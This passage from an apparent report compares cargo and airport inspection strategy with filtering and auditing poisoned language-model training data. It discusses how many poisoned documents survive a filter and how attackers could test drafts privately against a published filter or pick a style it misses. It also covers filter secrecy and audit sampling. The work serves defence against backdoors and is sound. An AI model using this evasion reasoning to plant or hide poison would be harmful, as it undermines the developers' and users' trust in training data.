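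The attacker may not be able to observe the odds, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) points out that a defender who is unsure about this has no clear choice of strategy. In the two-port example, the 120–80 split is best whether or not the smuggler has been watching, because the inspector's only aim is to reduce the smuggler's profit. Observation can change the best strategy when the two sides value the outcomes differently.

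Smugglers can also split a load among several routes and wait between shipments. *Stop Nuclear Smuggling Through Efficient Container Inspection* (Wang, Guo and An, 2017) models this behavior. The inspector sets the share of containers to check on each shipping line at each port, and the smuggler, who knows these shares, plans a sequence of shipments. If officers find an illegal container, they bring in extra inspectors for the next period, so the smuggler may do better to hold back the rest of the load. The model's inspection plans did significantly better than simple rules of thumb on both simulated and real shipping networks.

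### How much inspection deters an attack

With 200 inspections, smuggling still pays. To reduce the average profit to zero at both ports, the inspector would have to open 20% of containers at A and 16% at B, or 360 a week. In general, if success brings a gain G and discovery a loss L, an inspection rate of x leaves an average profit of G − x(G + L). Smuggling stops paying when

x = G/(G + L)

For a gain of 100, the required rate depends on the loss as follows.

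| Loss if officers find the load | Inspection rate needed to deter |
|---:|---:|
| 900 | 10% |
| 400 | 20% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 0 | 100% |

Bier and Haphuriwat developed a fuller version for weapons smuggled into the United States in *Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect* (2011). In their model, the inspector announces an inspection rate in advance and tries to minimise the expected loss. Attackers weigh their reward against the cost of the attempt and the harm from any retaliation, such as the dismantling of their network. Bier and Haphuriwat suggest that threatening retaliation may help if the threat is credible. A companion study based on public data, *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (2011), found that deterrence probably requires inspecting every container unless retaliation would do the attacker great harm.

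These models assume that attackers know what they could lose. But according to a review of Bier and Haphuriwat's paper, law enforcement agencies do not calculate or publish the cost of retaliation, so criminals cannot take it into account.

### Probing with harmless trial runs

Smugglers who can see how officers treat them don't need to read the agency's rules. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, made this argument about CAPS, a computer system that chose which US air passengers to check more thoroughly. The profile was secret, but passengers could tell when officers gave them extra attention. A terrorist group could therefore send unarmed members on ordinary flights and note who wasn't flagged. It could then choose an attacker who had passed several times.

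Suppose officers can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search finds a weapon 75% of the time and ordinary screening finds one 25% of the time (Chakrabarti and Strauss chose both rates arbitrarily). If officers pick the 8% at random, they stop 29% of attackers (0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25%). Now suppose they search the 6% of passengers who best fit the profile and another 2% at random. An attacker who is sure not to fit the profile faces only the random searches, and officers stop 26% of such attackers.

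Without probing, the profile could do far better. If it flagged 60% of attackers, the same officers would stop 56% of them. Probing would have to push the share of attackers flagged below 6% for the profile to do worse than random selection. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each of several sets of risk scores, including some in which terrorists scored much higher than other passengers on average. When the group required four unflagged trips before attacking, the profile did worse than random selection, and when the group required six, the profile was useless.

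The argument assumes that the group has many members who differ enough for some to escape the profile, that their scores stay much the same between flights, and that trial runs carry no penalty. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, question the first assumption and add that probing may deter attackers. In their example, the computer has a 60% chance of rating a lone terrorist high-risk. His attack would succeed 15% of the time if he is rated high-risk and 80% of the time if he is rated low-risk, and he requires at least a 25% chance of success to attack. Without a trial run, his overall chance is 41%, so he attacks. With one, he learns his rating and gives up if it is high, which lowers the overall chance of a successful attack to 32% (40% × 80%).

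This result depends on the group having no one to replace him. If the group had two candidates with independent ratings, at least one would be low-risk 64% of the time, and the attack would succeed 51% of the time. Probing therefore helps attackers who can keep trying with new people and may discourage those who can't.

One remedy is to keep a minimum rate of random inspection everywhere, as CAPS did with its small random share. Hoogstrate and Klaassen build this into their search models, which give every item that could be the target some chance of inspection. In the airport example, raising the random share from 2% to 8% would remove any gain from probing, but it would leave no searches for the profile. If the profile flags 60% of attackers who don't probe, the 6–2 split stops more attackers overall than random selection unless at least 90% of attackers know how to avoid the profile.

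Officers can also change the profile at random intervals, so that attackers learn less from an unflagged trip about whether they will be flagged on the next one. Martonosi and Barnett would put more effort into the ordinary screening that everyone goes through. In their model, each percentage point added to ordinary detection stops about one more attacker in 100, if thorough searches keep the same advantage over ordinary screening. In their example, each point added to the profile's ability to flag terrorists stops only about 0.65 more per 100, because a flagged attacker may still get through.

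### When being caught costs almost nothing

Someone who anonymously poisons a web corpus is close to the bottom row of the deterrence table, because when a page is deleted, they lose only the little effort and money it took to write and post it. Without a further penalty, filtering can deter an attack only by making it take more effort or money.

As the previous section showed, a filter that removes a fraction r of the poison leaves about (1 − r)k of the k documents planted. For K documents to survive, the attacker must plant

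k = K/(1 − r)

The filter therefore multiplies the number of documents the attacker must plant by 1/(1 − r). If K is 250, a filter that removes 90% of the planted documents raises the number to 2,500. With 2,500 planted, slightly fewer than 250 would survive about half the time, so an attacker who wanted a 95% chance of reaching 250 would plant about 2,760.

The costs below assume an invented price of 10 cents per document.

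| Share of poison removed | Documents needed for 250 survivors | Cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 250 | $25 |
| 90% | 2,500 | $250 |
| 99% | 25,000 | $2,500 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | $25,000 |

If an attack is worth $10,000 to the attacker, the filter has to remove more than 99.75% of the poison to make the attack unprofitable. Raising the price of each document also helps. A site that made new accounts ten times more expensive to create could increase the attacker's costs as much as a filter that removed 90% of the poison.

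In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply the same arithmetic to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. Even if a filter removed 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would need to plant only 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poison to compromise a model. But 287 million tokens is about 250,000 documents, and planting that many on sites that crawlers visit may be hard even if writing them is cheap.

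The formula can also mislead, as average recall can. If the filter catches everything written in one style and nothing in another, an attacker using the first style gains nothing by planting ten times as many documents. The attacker needs to find the style that passes the filter, where 250 documents are enough.

### When volume gives the attacker away

An attacker who has to plant ten times as much poison to get past a filter leaves ten times as much for auditors to find, but the extra poison helps auditors only if their search includes the documents the filter deleted. Suppose a filter deletes 2% of a billion-document corpus, including 90% of the poison. If the attacker plants 2,500 poisoned documents, the filter deletes 2,250 and leaves 250. Auditors who read a random million of the remaining documents have about a 23% chance of finding any poison, which is almost the same as if the attacker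 had planted 250 and the developer had used no filter.

The deleted pile is much more informative. It holds 20 million documents, of which about one in 8,900 is poisoned. Auditors who read a random 30,000 of these, about three months' work for one person, have a 97% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, assuming they recognise it. If the attacker had planted only 250, the chance would be 29%. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the documents their filters remove and read a sample of them.

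Volume also helps when the poisoned documents resemble one another, because one find can lead to the rest. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested this on images in *SAGE*. They assumed that experts had identified a few poisoned images and some clean ones in a small sample of the training data. Software then compared every other image with this sample and flagged those that most resembled the poisoned ones. In a set of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, two confirmed poisoned images were enough to find most of the rest if the clean examples covered all the image categories evenly.

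This was easier than searching a web corpus because one image in 100 was poisoned, compared with one document in 4 million in the running example. Han and colleagues did not test text. They note that attackers could make poisoned examples less alike, which would probably make each one less effective, and they leave that trade-off for future work. An attacker who needs more documents may also have to reuse accounts, websites or templates, which would give auditors more to search for.

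### Who moves last

In the port example, the inspector sets the rates and the smuggler responds. Data poisoning can reverse this order. The attacker has to post the documents before a crawler copies them, and the developer can then inspect the copy with tests that did not exist when the attacker wrote them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes the standard poisoning problem as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker commits first. This order is the basis for Anthropic's view, mentioned earlier, that poisoning somewhat favours the defender. Graf and colleagues note that attackers have little or no direct control over crawling and filtering, and this also helps the developer.

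Some of the best evidence for the advantage comes from facial recognition. Fawkes and LowKey make tiny changes to people's pictures before they post them, so that facial recognition systems trained on the pictures fail to recognise them. The people using these tools are technically the attackers. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, found that newer recognition models defeated both tools within a year of their release. A company that had kept the altered pictures could simply wait for a newer model. It could also run the public tools on other pictures and use the results to train its system to recognise people despite the changes, or to detect altered pictures with near-perfect accuracy.

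Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that there can be no arms race in facial recognition, because a company can apply each new defence to the pictures it already has and ignore newer ones until it has a defence for those too. Faces change slowly, so old pictures remain useful. A language model developer could also train only on older text, but the model would then lack information about recent events and new software. A better detector next year can help clean the same archive for the next model, but it will not protect a model released this year.

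The game also has many rounds, because there is a new crawl every month. The attacker moves first in each round, and can change the pages and try again in the next. What the attacker learns between rounds depends on the developer. An air passenger finds out within minutes about being flagged, while someone who posts a poisoned page may never know whether a private filter deleted it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues similarly point out that people who alter their photographs usually cannot test the company's model.

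Publishing the filter gives the last move back to the attacker, who can test poisoned examples against it before posting them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools meant to poison AI training data, has already run a similar test, putting 968 text responses and 1,003 code responses through the kinds of filters that developers use to build public training sets.

This changes the meaning of the 1/(1 − r) formula. Suppose a public filter rejects 90% of an attacker's drafts. The attacker can write 2,500, test them privately and post only the 250 that pass. The filter then makes the attacker write more but not post more, so auditors have no extra documents to find among those it deletes. The terrorist cell in *Carnival Booth* has to probe the screening by sending some of its limited number of members to the airport, whereas this attacker can probe the filter in private with an almost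 unlimited supply of drafts from a language model.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters confidential for this reason and dividing knowledge of them among separate teams, so that no single insider can reveal the whole system. They acknowledge that this division could slow the teams and lead to worse filters. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find a filter's weaknesses. As a compromise, a developer could publish the general quality filters and keep a few checks for poison private.

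Kim and colleagues come closest to applying security games to training data. Their main concern is poisoning by the people developers pay to rate models' answers. They accept that the attacker acts first, but they would still design the audit as if the attacker partly knew its rules, because contributors can often learn whose work gets rechecked. They recommend random audits instead of relying on secrecy alone, since even a small leak can expose a fixed pattern. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, and they say that estimating how much harm each poisoned example would do remains a major obstacle.

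A developer can keep more of the advantage by finalizing the corpus before choosing what to audit. If auditors draw their random sample after the corpus is final, attackers cannot have written poison to avoid that sample. Han and colleagues rely on a similar order. Even an attacker who knew their software in full would not know which images the experts would check.

The defender also moves last when poison is found after training, but responding is more expensive by then. The developer may have to retrain the model or try to remove the backdoor. If the model is already public, the attacker may have used the backdoor, and if the weights have been released, the developer cannot recall other people's copies.

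## What container inspection records show

The game-theory models assume that inspectors know how well their targeting works. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has struggled to measure this, even with millions of containers a year to learn from. The most detailed public figures are in *Supply Chain Security* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It shows how often CBP's software had marked a shipment as high-risk before officers found something in it. The software seems to have done only slightly better than chance, but the figures are too weak to rule out much better or much worse performance.

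### How the Automated Targeting System works

CBP introduced the Automated Targeting System in 1999. It works from data that shipping companies and importers must send in advance. Under the 24-hour rule, a carrier submits its cargo manifest, which describes each shipment, 24 hours before loading at the foreign port. Under the later 10+2 rule, the importer adds ten items, such as the country of origin, and the carrier adds two more, a plan of where each container sits on the ship and messages that track the containers' movements. Before that rule, the system relied mainly on the manifest, which terrorism experts, traders and port inspectors had described to GAO as one of the least reliable or useful sources for targeting.

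The software combines all its data on a shipment into a single record. A shipment may fill several containers or share one with other shipments, so the software scores each shipment rather than each container.

Next, the software applies two types of targeting rule. Tactical rules usually look for specific data entries that match current intelligence, and CBP can often change them quickly. Strategic rules look for more general threats or for relationships between pieces of data, and CBP tests them repeatedly before changing them. Some rules check whether a company or person involved matches a known terrorist or someone who has broken US law before, and others check whether a required address is missing.

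Each rule has a weight, which the software adds to a shipment's score if the rule detects a possible threat. In an invented example, a missing address adds 20 points, an unusual route 15 and an importer's past violation 50, so a shipment with only the first two scores 35. CBP sorts the totals into low, medium and high risk. Members of its trusted-trader programme are more likely to get low scores, which gives smugglers a reason to pose as members.

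Officers called targeters must then review the data for every medium-risk and high-risk shipment, and hold the high-risk ones for examination unless further research resolves the concern. They may search the web, business records or visa files, and sometimes find that a clerical error caused the score. They can also choose low-risk shipments for examination. Targeters at all six targeting units that GAO visited described the score as a starting point, and five of the units reviewed every shipment regardless of its score.

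An examination can be an X-ray or gamma-ray image of the container, or a physical search. If an image suggests a threat, officers may open the container. CBP staff at foreign ports can also ask local officials to examine a container before it is loaded, and CBP can order a carrier not to load a shipment.

### How many containers officers inspect

Saying that customs "inspects" a share of cargo can mean several different checks. About 13.4 million containers arrived at US seaports in fiscal 2011, and GAO reports that customs imaged 4.13% of them, or roughly 550,000. These included some that ports selected regardless of risk, such as every seventh container off a ship. The Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025) gives a rate of about 2% for fiscal 2024.

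| Check | Share of sea containers |
|---|---|
| Software scores the shipping data | All |
| The container passes through a radiation detector | About 99% in 2012 |
| Officers take an image of the contents | 4.13% in fiscal 2011, about 2% in fiscal 2024 |
| Officers search the container by hand | Neither source gives a separate figure |

The 2% is best treated as approximate, because official figures for other traffic conflict. The Congressional Research Service reports that CBP imaged 15% of arriving commercial trucks and 1% of passenger vehicles in fiscal 2024. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, reports 27% of commercial vehicles and 8% of passenger vehicles at land crossings for the same year. Neither source explains the difference.

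### How often the score flagged a threat

CBP measures its scoring by the true positive rate (recall) and the false positive rate, which it calculates from shipments that officers have examined. From summer 2011 to spring 2012, 6.3% of the shipments in which officers found a potential threat had a high-risk score. The rest had medium or low scores. Of the examined shipments in which officers found no threat, 3.6% had a high-risk score.

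If CBP had given out high-risk labels by lottery, it would have expected the same percentage in both groups. Instead, shipments with a threat were 1.75 times as likely to have the label as harmless ones (6.3 ÷ 3.6). This is very close to the lift, which compares the 6.3% with the share of all examined shipments that had the label. If officers found threats in 1% of examinations, for example, that share would be

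0.01 × 6.3% + 0.99 × 3.6% = 3.63%

and the lift would be 1.74. For every 1,000 shipments with a threat, the score flagged 63, and a lottery handing out labels at the same rate would have flagged about 36.

The two rates also show that only 3.6% to 6.3% of examined shipments were high-risk, so at least 93.7% had scored medium or low. Officers chose those for other reasons, including their own research, searches for drugs and routine checks on containers of any score. Most of the threats in the data were found in shipments without a high score. The figures therefore describe one label from one set of national security rules, not how well the software and the officers work together.

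### Why the real lift could be higher or lower

CBP can count threats only in the shipments that officers examine, most of which are not chosen at random. This example uses invented numbers that reproduce the two published rates. Suppose a million shipments arrive, and officers examine 40,000, including every high-risk one, and find threats in 400. About 25 of those 400 had high-risk scores, as did about 1,426 of the 39,600 harmless shipments. Officers therefore find threats in 25 of 1,451 high-risk shipments, or 1.7%, compared with 1% of all the shipments they examine.

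Whether the score is better than random selection depends on how many of the million shipments held threats, including the 960,000 that officers never examined.

| Share of all shipments with a threat | Lift of a high-risk score over random selection | Share of all threats with a high-risk score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 17 | 2.5% |
| 0.2% | 8.6 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1.7 | 0.25% |
| 2% | 0.9 | 0.13% |

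In the top two rows, officers are good at choosing which other shipments to examine, so the published figures compare the score with skilled human selection and greatly understate its lift over random selection. In the bottom row, both the score and the officers' other choices are worse than random. In all four rows, the score catches less than 6.3% of the threats because the unexamined shipments contain threats too.

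A developer who measures a filter using only the documents that reviewers happened to read would have the same problem.

The definition of a threat is also uncertain. CBP had never found a terrorist weapon in a cargo container, so it had no real cases to test the score against. A consulting firm instead defined a substitute set of shipments, with materials or behaviour that it believed resembled those of a terrorist shipment. GAO points out that nobody could check this belief. In 2012, CBP was still working out what "national security" should mean for the score and which finds should count as threats.

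The absence of real cases is weak evidence that there were none. Suppose CBP had picked its 550,000 containers at random in fiscal 2011 and its images would have revealed any weapon. Even if about 70 of the year's 13.4 million containers had held weapons, there would have been a 5% chance that officers imaged none of them. (This leaves out the radiation detectors, which would have caught some kinds of weapon.)

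Known spam and planted test documents, the substitutes available to auditors of training data, have the same limitation.

A third weakness is that CBP calculated the rates differently for its previous and new sets of rules, and GAO concluded that the two sets of rates could not be meaningfully compared. The true positive rate was about 20% under the previous rules from late fiscal 2009 through fiscal 2010, and generally below 10% under the new ones. Scoring the same examined shipments with both sets of rules, using one definition of a threat, would have given a fairer comparison.

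### Eighteen months without an assessment

Before it switched rules, CBP developed five alternative sets and narrowed them to two that used the new 10+2 data and current information about countries of interest. It estimated how many shipments each would mark as high-risk, which would affect officers' workload. But it could not show GAO any evidence that the set it chose was better at finding threats than the other candidate or the old rules.

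The new rules took effect in early 2011, but CBP did not calculate their true and false positive rates until summer 2012. Its plan called for regular assessments, which officials said were supposed to be quarterly. They said staff had not been consistently available to do the work since the consulting firm's contract ended in July 2011. CBP had also never set a target for either rate, so GAO could not say whether a true positive rate of 6.3% was low enough, or a false positive rate of 3.6% high enough, to call for new rules. CBP had already decided to hold a conference on updating the rules before it did the calculation.

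Changing the rules can also unintentionally change how many shipments officers inspect. In fiscal 2008, an update gave fewer shipments high-risk scores, and officers did not examine enough other shipments to make up the difference. This was one reason CBP missed that year's target for scanning containers.

Since May 2015, according to GAO's follow-up, CBP has had to compare any proposed set of rules with the existing one. It must also review the rules if they miss a performance target for two quarters in a row. The follow-up does not include the target or show whether the rules have met it, so the 2012 figures are still the only detailed ones here.

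In 2015, CBP required its imaging programme to inspect 100% of "high-risk" commercial vehicles and containerised cargo. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) found that CBP had never clearly defined "high-risk" for this purpose. Officials told GAO that they did not know how CBP had meant to measure the requirement, so they had not reported any results. A developer could make a similar mistake by promising that experts will read every high-risk document without first setting the score at which a document counts as high-risk.

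Software developers can test new rules before using them more easily than CBP can. A developer can run the old and new filters over the same stored documents, including any known poisoned ones, and examine the documents that only one filter flags. CBP can rescore old shipping records, but it cannot open containers that left the port years ago.

### What random inspections can measure

Examining a random sample is the way to find out which row of the earlier table is right. CBP's Compliance Measurement Program randomly selects shipments and checks whether they comply with security and trade laws. In 2004, GAO recommended that the agency run a random sampling programme that officers could not waive. If officers could skip shipments that looked harmless or were awkward to unload, the sample would no longer be random.

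GAO's *Cargo Container Inspections* (2006) reports that CBP planned to examine 30,000 randomly selected shipments in fiscal 2006. In the invented example, inspectors would find about 30 threats in a sample of that size if 0.1% of shipments held one, and about 300 if 1% did. That difference would show quite clearly whether a high-risk score had a lift of 17 or 1.7.

But CBP could not make the comparison at the time because it kept the results of random and targeted examinations in separate systems and had no way to combine them. It was also adjusting its rules in response to intelligence and officers' suggestions, without systematically using the findings of routine inspections. In 2008 it introduced a system to record examination findings, and GAO later judged its sampling method statistically valid.

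Meanwhile, the consulting firm had developed a way for CBP to measure how much better or worse the score performed than random selection, which is the right comparison. GAO's 2012 report describes this measure but gives no values for it, and GAO's full 2006 assessment is not public because it contains sensitive information. The public reports therefore do not include the result.

In the billion-document example, a random sample of 30,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including a poisoned document. The sample size that works for ordinary customs violations fails for terrorist weapons because they, too, are so rare. Random samples of documents can still measure more common problems, such as spam or machine-generated text, and show how many harmless documents a filter removes.

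Even a well-drawn sample covers only the items on the list it comes from. CBP estimates its lost revenue by checking a statistical sample of import declarations, the forms for goods that enter US commerce. Cargo travelling "in bond" is not yet on that list. It can cross the country duty-free, as long as it then leaves or goes through customs at another port. *CBP Needs to Improve its Accountability of Merchandise Transported In-Bond* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general, found that the sample therefore misses goods that disappear on the way. CBP had a separate programme for measuring in-bond compliance, but it also left out overdue shipments, which are the most suspicious because the goods may have entered the country illegally.

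CBP could not tell Treasury OIG how many records were overdue. Two automated reports for fiscal 2020 originally listed 1.23 million overdue records, but the total fell to about 737,000 after CBP corrected an error in the software's logic. One report, on cargo that had not reached its destination port on time, went from 516,080 records to zero. The auditors still doubted that report's accuracy.

Training data could have similar gaps. A developer might audit a random sample of web pages and then add code, scanned books or purchased datasets from other sources. The audit would not cover those additions, however carefully the developer drew the sample. Auditors should sample from the final list of documents the model will train on.

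### Hit rates in Canada

The Canada Border Services Agency's internal *Audit of the targeting process in the marine mode* reports the yield of targeted sea cargo examinations. A hit here is an examination that the agency's targeting centre requested and that had a positive result. The yield was 0.9% in fiscal year 2020–21 and 1.1% in 2021–22, below a goal of 1.5% to 2.0%. At 1.1%, officers carried out about 91 examinations for each hit.

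The Canadian figures are the share of examinations that found anything, while the American 6.3% is the share of shipments with a high score among those in which officers found a threat. The definition of a hit also differs, because CBP counted only its substitutes for national security threats.

CBSA gives several possible reasons for the low yield. The main targeting software had gone 10 years without an update to its risk rules. Officers partly made up for this with a newer spreadsheet-based tool, which analysts could update every day. The agency also sent some low- and medium-risk containers for examination to meet minimum volumes agreed with the private companies that run the examination sites. It sent others because their shipping data was incomplete.

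Examinations made to fill a quota can lower the average yield even if the targeting rules are good. Suppose half the examinations follow a real suspicion and yield 2%, while the other half fill the quota and yield 0.2%. The overall yield is then 1.1%, the same as Canada's in 2021–22, although the targeting has met its goal. The agency adds that someone may tamper with a container between selection and examination, so an empty result does not always mean the officers chose badly.

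A low yield would not prove that targeting fails, because random examinations might have a much lower one. Canada's 1.1% would be a lift of 11 if random examinations had a yield of 0.1%, but targeting would be adding almost nothing if they also had a yield of about 1%. The audit doesn't give a random yield for sea cargo. For goods carried by travellers, an official CBSA performance indicator measures how many times higher the yield is for selective examinations than for random ones.

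Such a comparison depends on good records. Officers recorded the results of random, selective and targeted examinations poorly and inconsistently, according to PCB's *Audit Reveals CBSA Must Improve Marine Mode Commercial Program*, a customs broker's summary of a 2018 audit. Auditors of training data should likewise record why they chose each document, or nobody will be able to separate the targeted results from the random ones.

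Random inspection also costs carriers money, because in Canada they must pay for examinations even when they are selected by chance. *Chapter 5, Keeping The Border Open And Secure*, a 2008 report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Public Accounts, argued that carriers selected this way should not bear the cost alone. Auditors can read a random web page without delaying or charging its author, so developers have less reason to keep the random share of their audits small.

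### Flagged shipments that nobody examined

An accurate risk score helps only if an inspection follows. The Standing Committee on Public Accounts describes an audit of 20 containers that carriers had loaded for Canada without authorisation. Ten entered the country without the required advance targeting or any further examination. For another eight, the agency could not show whether it had ruled out a security risk before they arrived.

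The same audit examined lookouts, which are electronic alerts about particular people or shipments. In early 2007, officers failed to refer 13% of one centre's customs lookouts for further inspection. The agency replied that this centre issued less than 1% of all its lookouts, so the figure may not apply to the rest. Auditors also found that about one in five high-risk export shipments identified by the central targeting unit went unexamined at the port of exit, according to testimony in the House of Commons of Canada's *CIIT Committee Meeting*.

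Losses like these reduce a system's recall without affecting the accuracy of its scores. If a rule flags 80% of bad shipments and officers examine only 80% of those, they can find at most 64% of bad shipments. Software that filters training data usually runs as instructed, but documents can still get through if an engineer applies a filter to an older version of the corpus or a second copy enters from another source. Checking the final corpus for documents that a filter should have removed takes little effort because no one has to read them.

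### The mandate to scan every container

Congress tried to reduce the reliance on targeting by requiring officials to scan every US-bound container. In 2006 it ordered trials at three foreign ports, and in 2007 it required that, by July 2012, every container go through both radiation detection and imaging before loading. In May 2012, with the goal far from met, the Secretary of Homeland Security extended the deadline by two years. By then, all but one of the trial ports had gone back to scanning selected containers. The fiscal 2024 imaging rate of about 2% suggests that universal scanning is no closer.

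The case for the mandate begins with the harm one missed container could do. A nuclear weapon could go off in a port before US officers could inspect it, so the scanning has to take place overseas. If officials scan only some containers, security depends on the score, which flagged just 6.3% of the substitute threats that officers found. A study from the previous section also concluded that deterring nuclear smugglers probably requires inspecting every container, unless retaliation would hurt them badly.

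CBP officials, however, considered it unlikely that terrorists would smuggle such a weapon in a container. The Department of Homeland Security argued for measures that would protect cargo without delaying it. The law allows extensions when at least two of its listed conditions apply, including a lack of suitable equipment, a port without room for it, and a significant slowdown in trade. Foreign governments also have to cooperate, because the scanning takes place in their ports. In 2009, GAO recommended that CBP study whether full scanning was feasible and suggest cost-effective alternatives. CBP agreed but had not acted three years later.

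If CBP had scanned all 13.4 million containers that arrived in fiscal 2011, officers would have had to interpret about 24 times as many images as CBP took that year. If they had wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless containers, they would have had about 134,000 false alarms to resolve.

A 2021 law required CBP to plan for scanning, by 2027, every vehicle and train that enters by land. Benedict reports that the estimated cost of installing one scanner for commercial vehicles rose from $1.3 million in fiscal 2020 to $4.1 million in fiscal 2023. By February 2025, 52 of the first 153 scanners were fully working, and CBP did not expect to finish installing the rest until December 2029. Some crossings lacked enough staff to use the scanners they had, and three of the busiest had no room for scanners ahead of the inspection booths. CBP hoped to use software to pick out the images that most needed human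 review, but the Congressional Research Service reported in September 2025 that the software was not yet in use.

By 2012, radiation detectors were scanning about 99% of sea containers, probably because a container can pass through one on its way out of the port. The 2007 mandate was harder to meet because it added a slower check at foreign ports, which produces an image that someone has to interpret.

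## Field studies of how smugglers respond to targeting

Inspection records list what officers found but contain little about how smugglers responded to inspection. That response is easiest to see when a government tightens inspection for some cargo and leaves similar cargo alone. The Philippine government did this in 1990, and *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) used shipment records to track where the trade went. The smugglers were mostly importers of ordinary goods who wanted to pay less duty. Such evasion is far more common than drug smuggling or poisoned documents, so it is easier to measure.

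### A closed loophole in the Philippines

The Philippine government paid private firms to inspect goods abroad before shipping and report their value and tariff category, so that importers could not misstate them. From November 1989 to February 1992, the requirement covered only imports from nine Asian countries and territories, including Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Shipments with a declared value under $5,000 were exempt. Importers avoided inspection by splitting shipments or understating their value to get below this threshold. The government lowered the threshold to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November, both times without warning.

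As the inspection threshold fell, importers declared lower values to stay below it. In May, the share of imports from the nine countries declared at $2,500 to $5,000 dropped, and the share declared at $500 to $2,500 jumped. In November, the $500 to $2,500 share dropped too. Imports from all other countries, which needed no inspection at any value, showed no such pattern.

Few importers moved below $500, probably because splitting cargo into such small shipments costs too much. But licensed manufacturers in export processing zones were still exempt from the inspection abroad and could import materials without paying duty. Local informants told Yang that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market.

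| Share of imports by value | Nine countries, before | Nine countries, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Declared at $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Declared under $500 | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Sent to export processing zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

Yang subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in the nine, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes any trend common to both groups. In the main regression, the loophole's share of imports fell by 1.7 percentage points and the zones' share rose by 2.7. The combined share of all three routes rose by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.3, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5. Yang therefore could not reject the possibility that total duty avoidance stayed the same.

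It may seem odd that a crackdown could increase evasion. Yang's model explains how. Suppose an importer owes duty D and evades a share e of it. The importer's gain is

eD − ce² − F

where F is the fixed cost of setting up the method and c determines how fast the other costs rise as the importer evades more. The best choice is to evade a share D/(2c), for a gain of D²/(4c) − F.

In an invented example, an importer owes $100,000 in duty. The small-shipment loophole has c = 100 (in thousands of dollars) and no fixed cost, so the importer would evade half the duty there and gain $25,000. The zone has c = 62.5 and a fixed cost of $20,000, so the importer would evade 80% there but gain only $20,000, and therefore chooses the loophole. If the government then doubles the loophole's c to 200, the gain from using it falls to $12,500, and the importer switches to the zone and evades 80% instead of 50%.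 An importer who owes only $40,000 would lose money in the zone, so it keeps using the loophole but evades 10% instead of 20%.

The records fit this account, with more trade moving to the zones in products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. For a product with roughly average volume, a tariff 10 points higher went with an extra 1.6% of imports moving to the zones. This also suggests that importers weren't only avoiding the delay of an inspection, because the delay would bother them just as much at a low tariff.

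Yang estimates that the reform lost the government $36.8 million between December 1990 and February 1992. The government collected $21.9 million more duty on small shipments but lost $33.3 million through the zones. It also had to pay at least $225 for each inspection, even for a $500 shipment. The extra inspections cost $28.0 million, and the government saved only $2.7 million on shipments that no longer needed one. If inspections had been free, it would still have lost about $11.4 million.

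These figures show which routes the goods took, but not which importers broke the law. A manufacturer might have moved into a zone and legally stopped owing duty. Yang also had no data on individual importers, and so could not count how many stopped evading and how many switched routes. Goods that bypassed customs altogether do not appear in the records, so displacement may have been larger than the estimate. The comparison also assumes that the two groups of countries would have followed the same trend without the reform. Yang found no sign of them diverging in the 18 months before it.

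### Better risk information in Madagascar

A better risk assessment is useful only if inspectors act on it. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Madagascar, where importers often understate the value of their goods. The researchers worked with the customs agency and GasyNet, a public-private partnership that scores the risk of each import declaration.

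For about 5% of declarations, GasyNet also sent the inspector a detailed report on what the goods should cost. It chose risky declarations for this, so simply comparing declarations with and without reports would have exaggerated the reports' effect. The team instead estimated the effect using the share of declarations with the same risk score, port and month that received a report. This share affected a declaration's chance of getting a report but, the team argues, did not otherwise affect how the inspector treated it.

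By this estimate, a report made the inspector 21.7 percentage points more likely to record fraud. Without a report, inspectors recorded fraud in only 3.2% of declarations. A report also raised the tax collected by about 5%, or $441 on an average declaration, and cost about $250. But the importers had declared values averaging 37% less than GasyNet's, so inspectors recovered only a small part of the missing tax.

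The team then ran a randomised trial for 14 weeks from October 2018. Software picked high-risk declarations at random, and the customs agency's own risk analysts wrote detailed comments on them for the inspector. Among declarations without a GasyNet report, 992 were in the comment group and 4,733 were controls. The comments roughly doubled the share with recorded fraud, raising it by 3.1 percentage points, and increased tax by 1%. Clearance took about 27% longer. Only comments that gave a price or weight, or cited an earlier shipment, led inspectors to find more fraud.

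Another 196 declarations carried a notice that auditors would later review the inspector's work. Inspectors scanned more of these shipments but did not find more fraud or collect more tax. The group was so small that the trial could have missed a modest effect. The notice also did not mention penalties, and in an earlier survey only 6% of inspectors thought their agency punished unethical behaviour.

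Inspectors made less use of GasyNet's information when more money was at stake. When an importer had declared half the value GasyNet estimated, inspectors raised the declared value by about 22% if the potential tax was under $10,000, but by only 10% if it was higher. Chalendard and colleagues suspect bribery, since honest inspectors would have more reason to correct declarations with more tax at stake.

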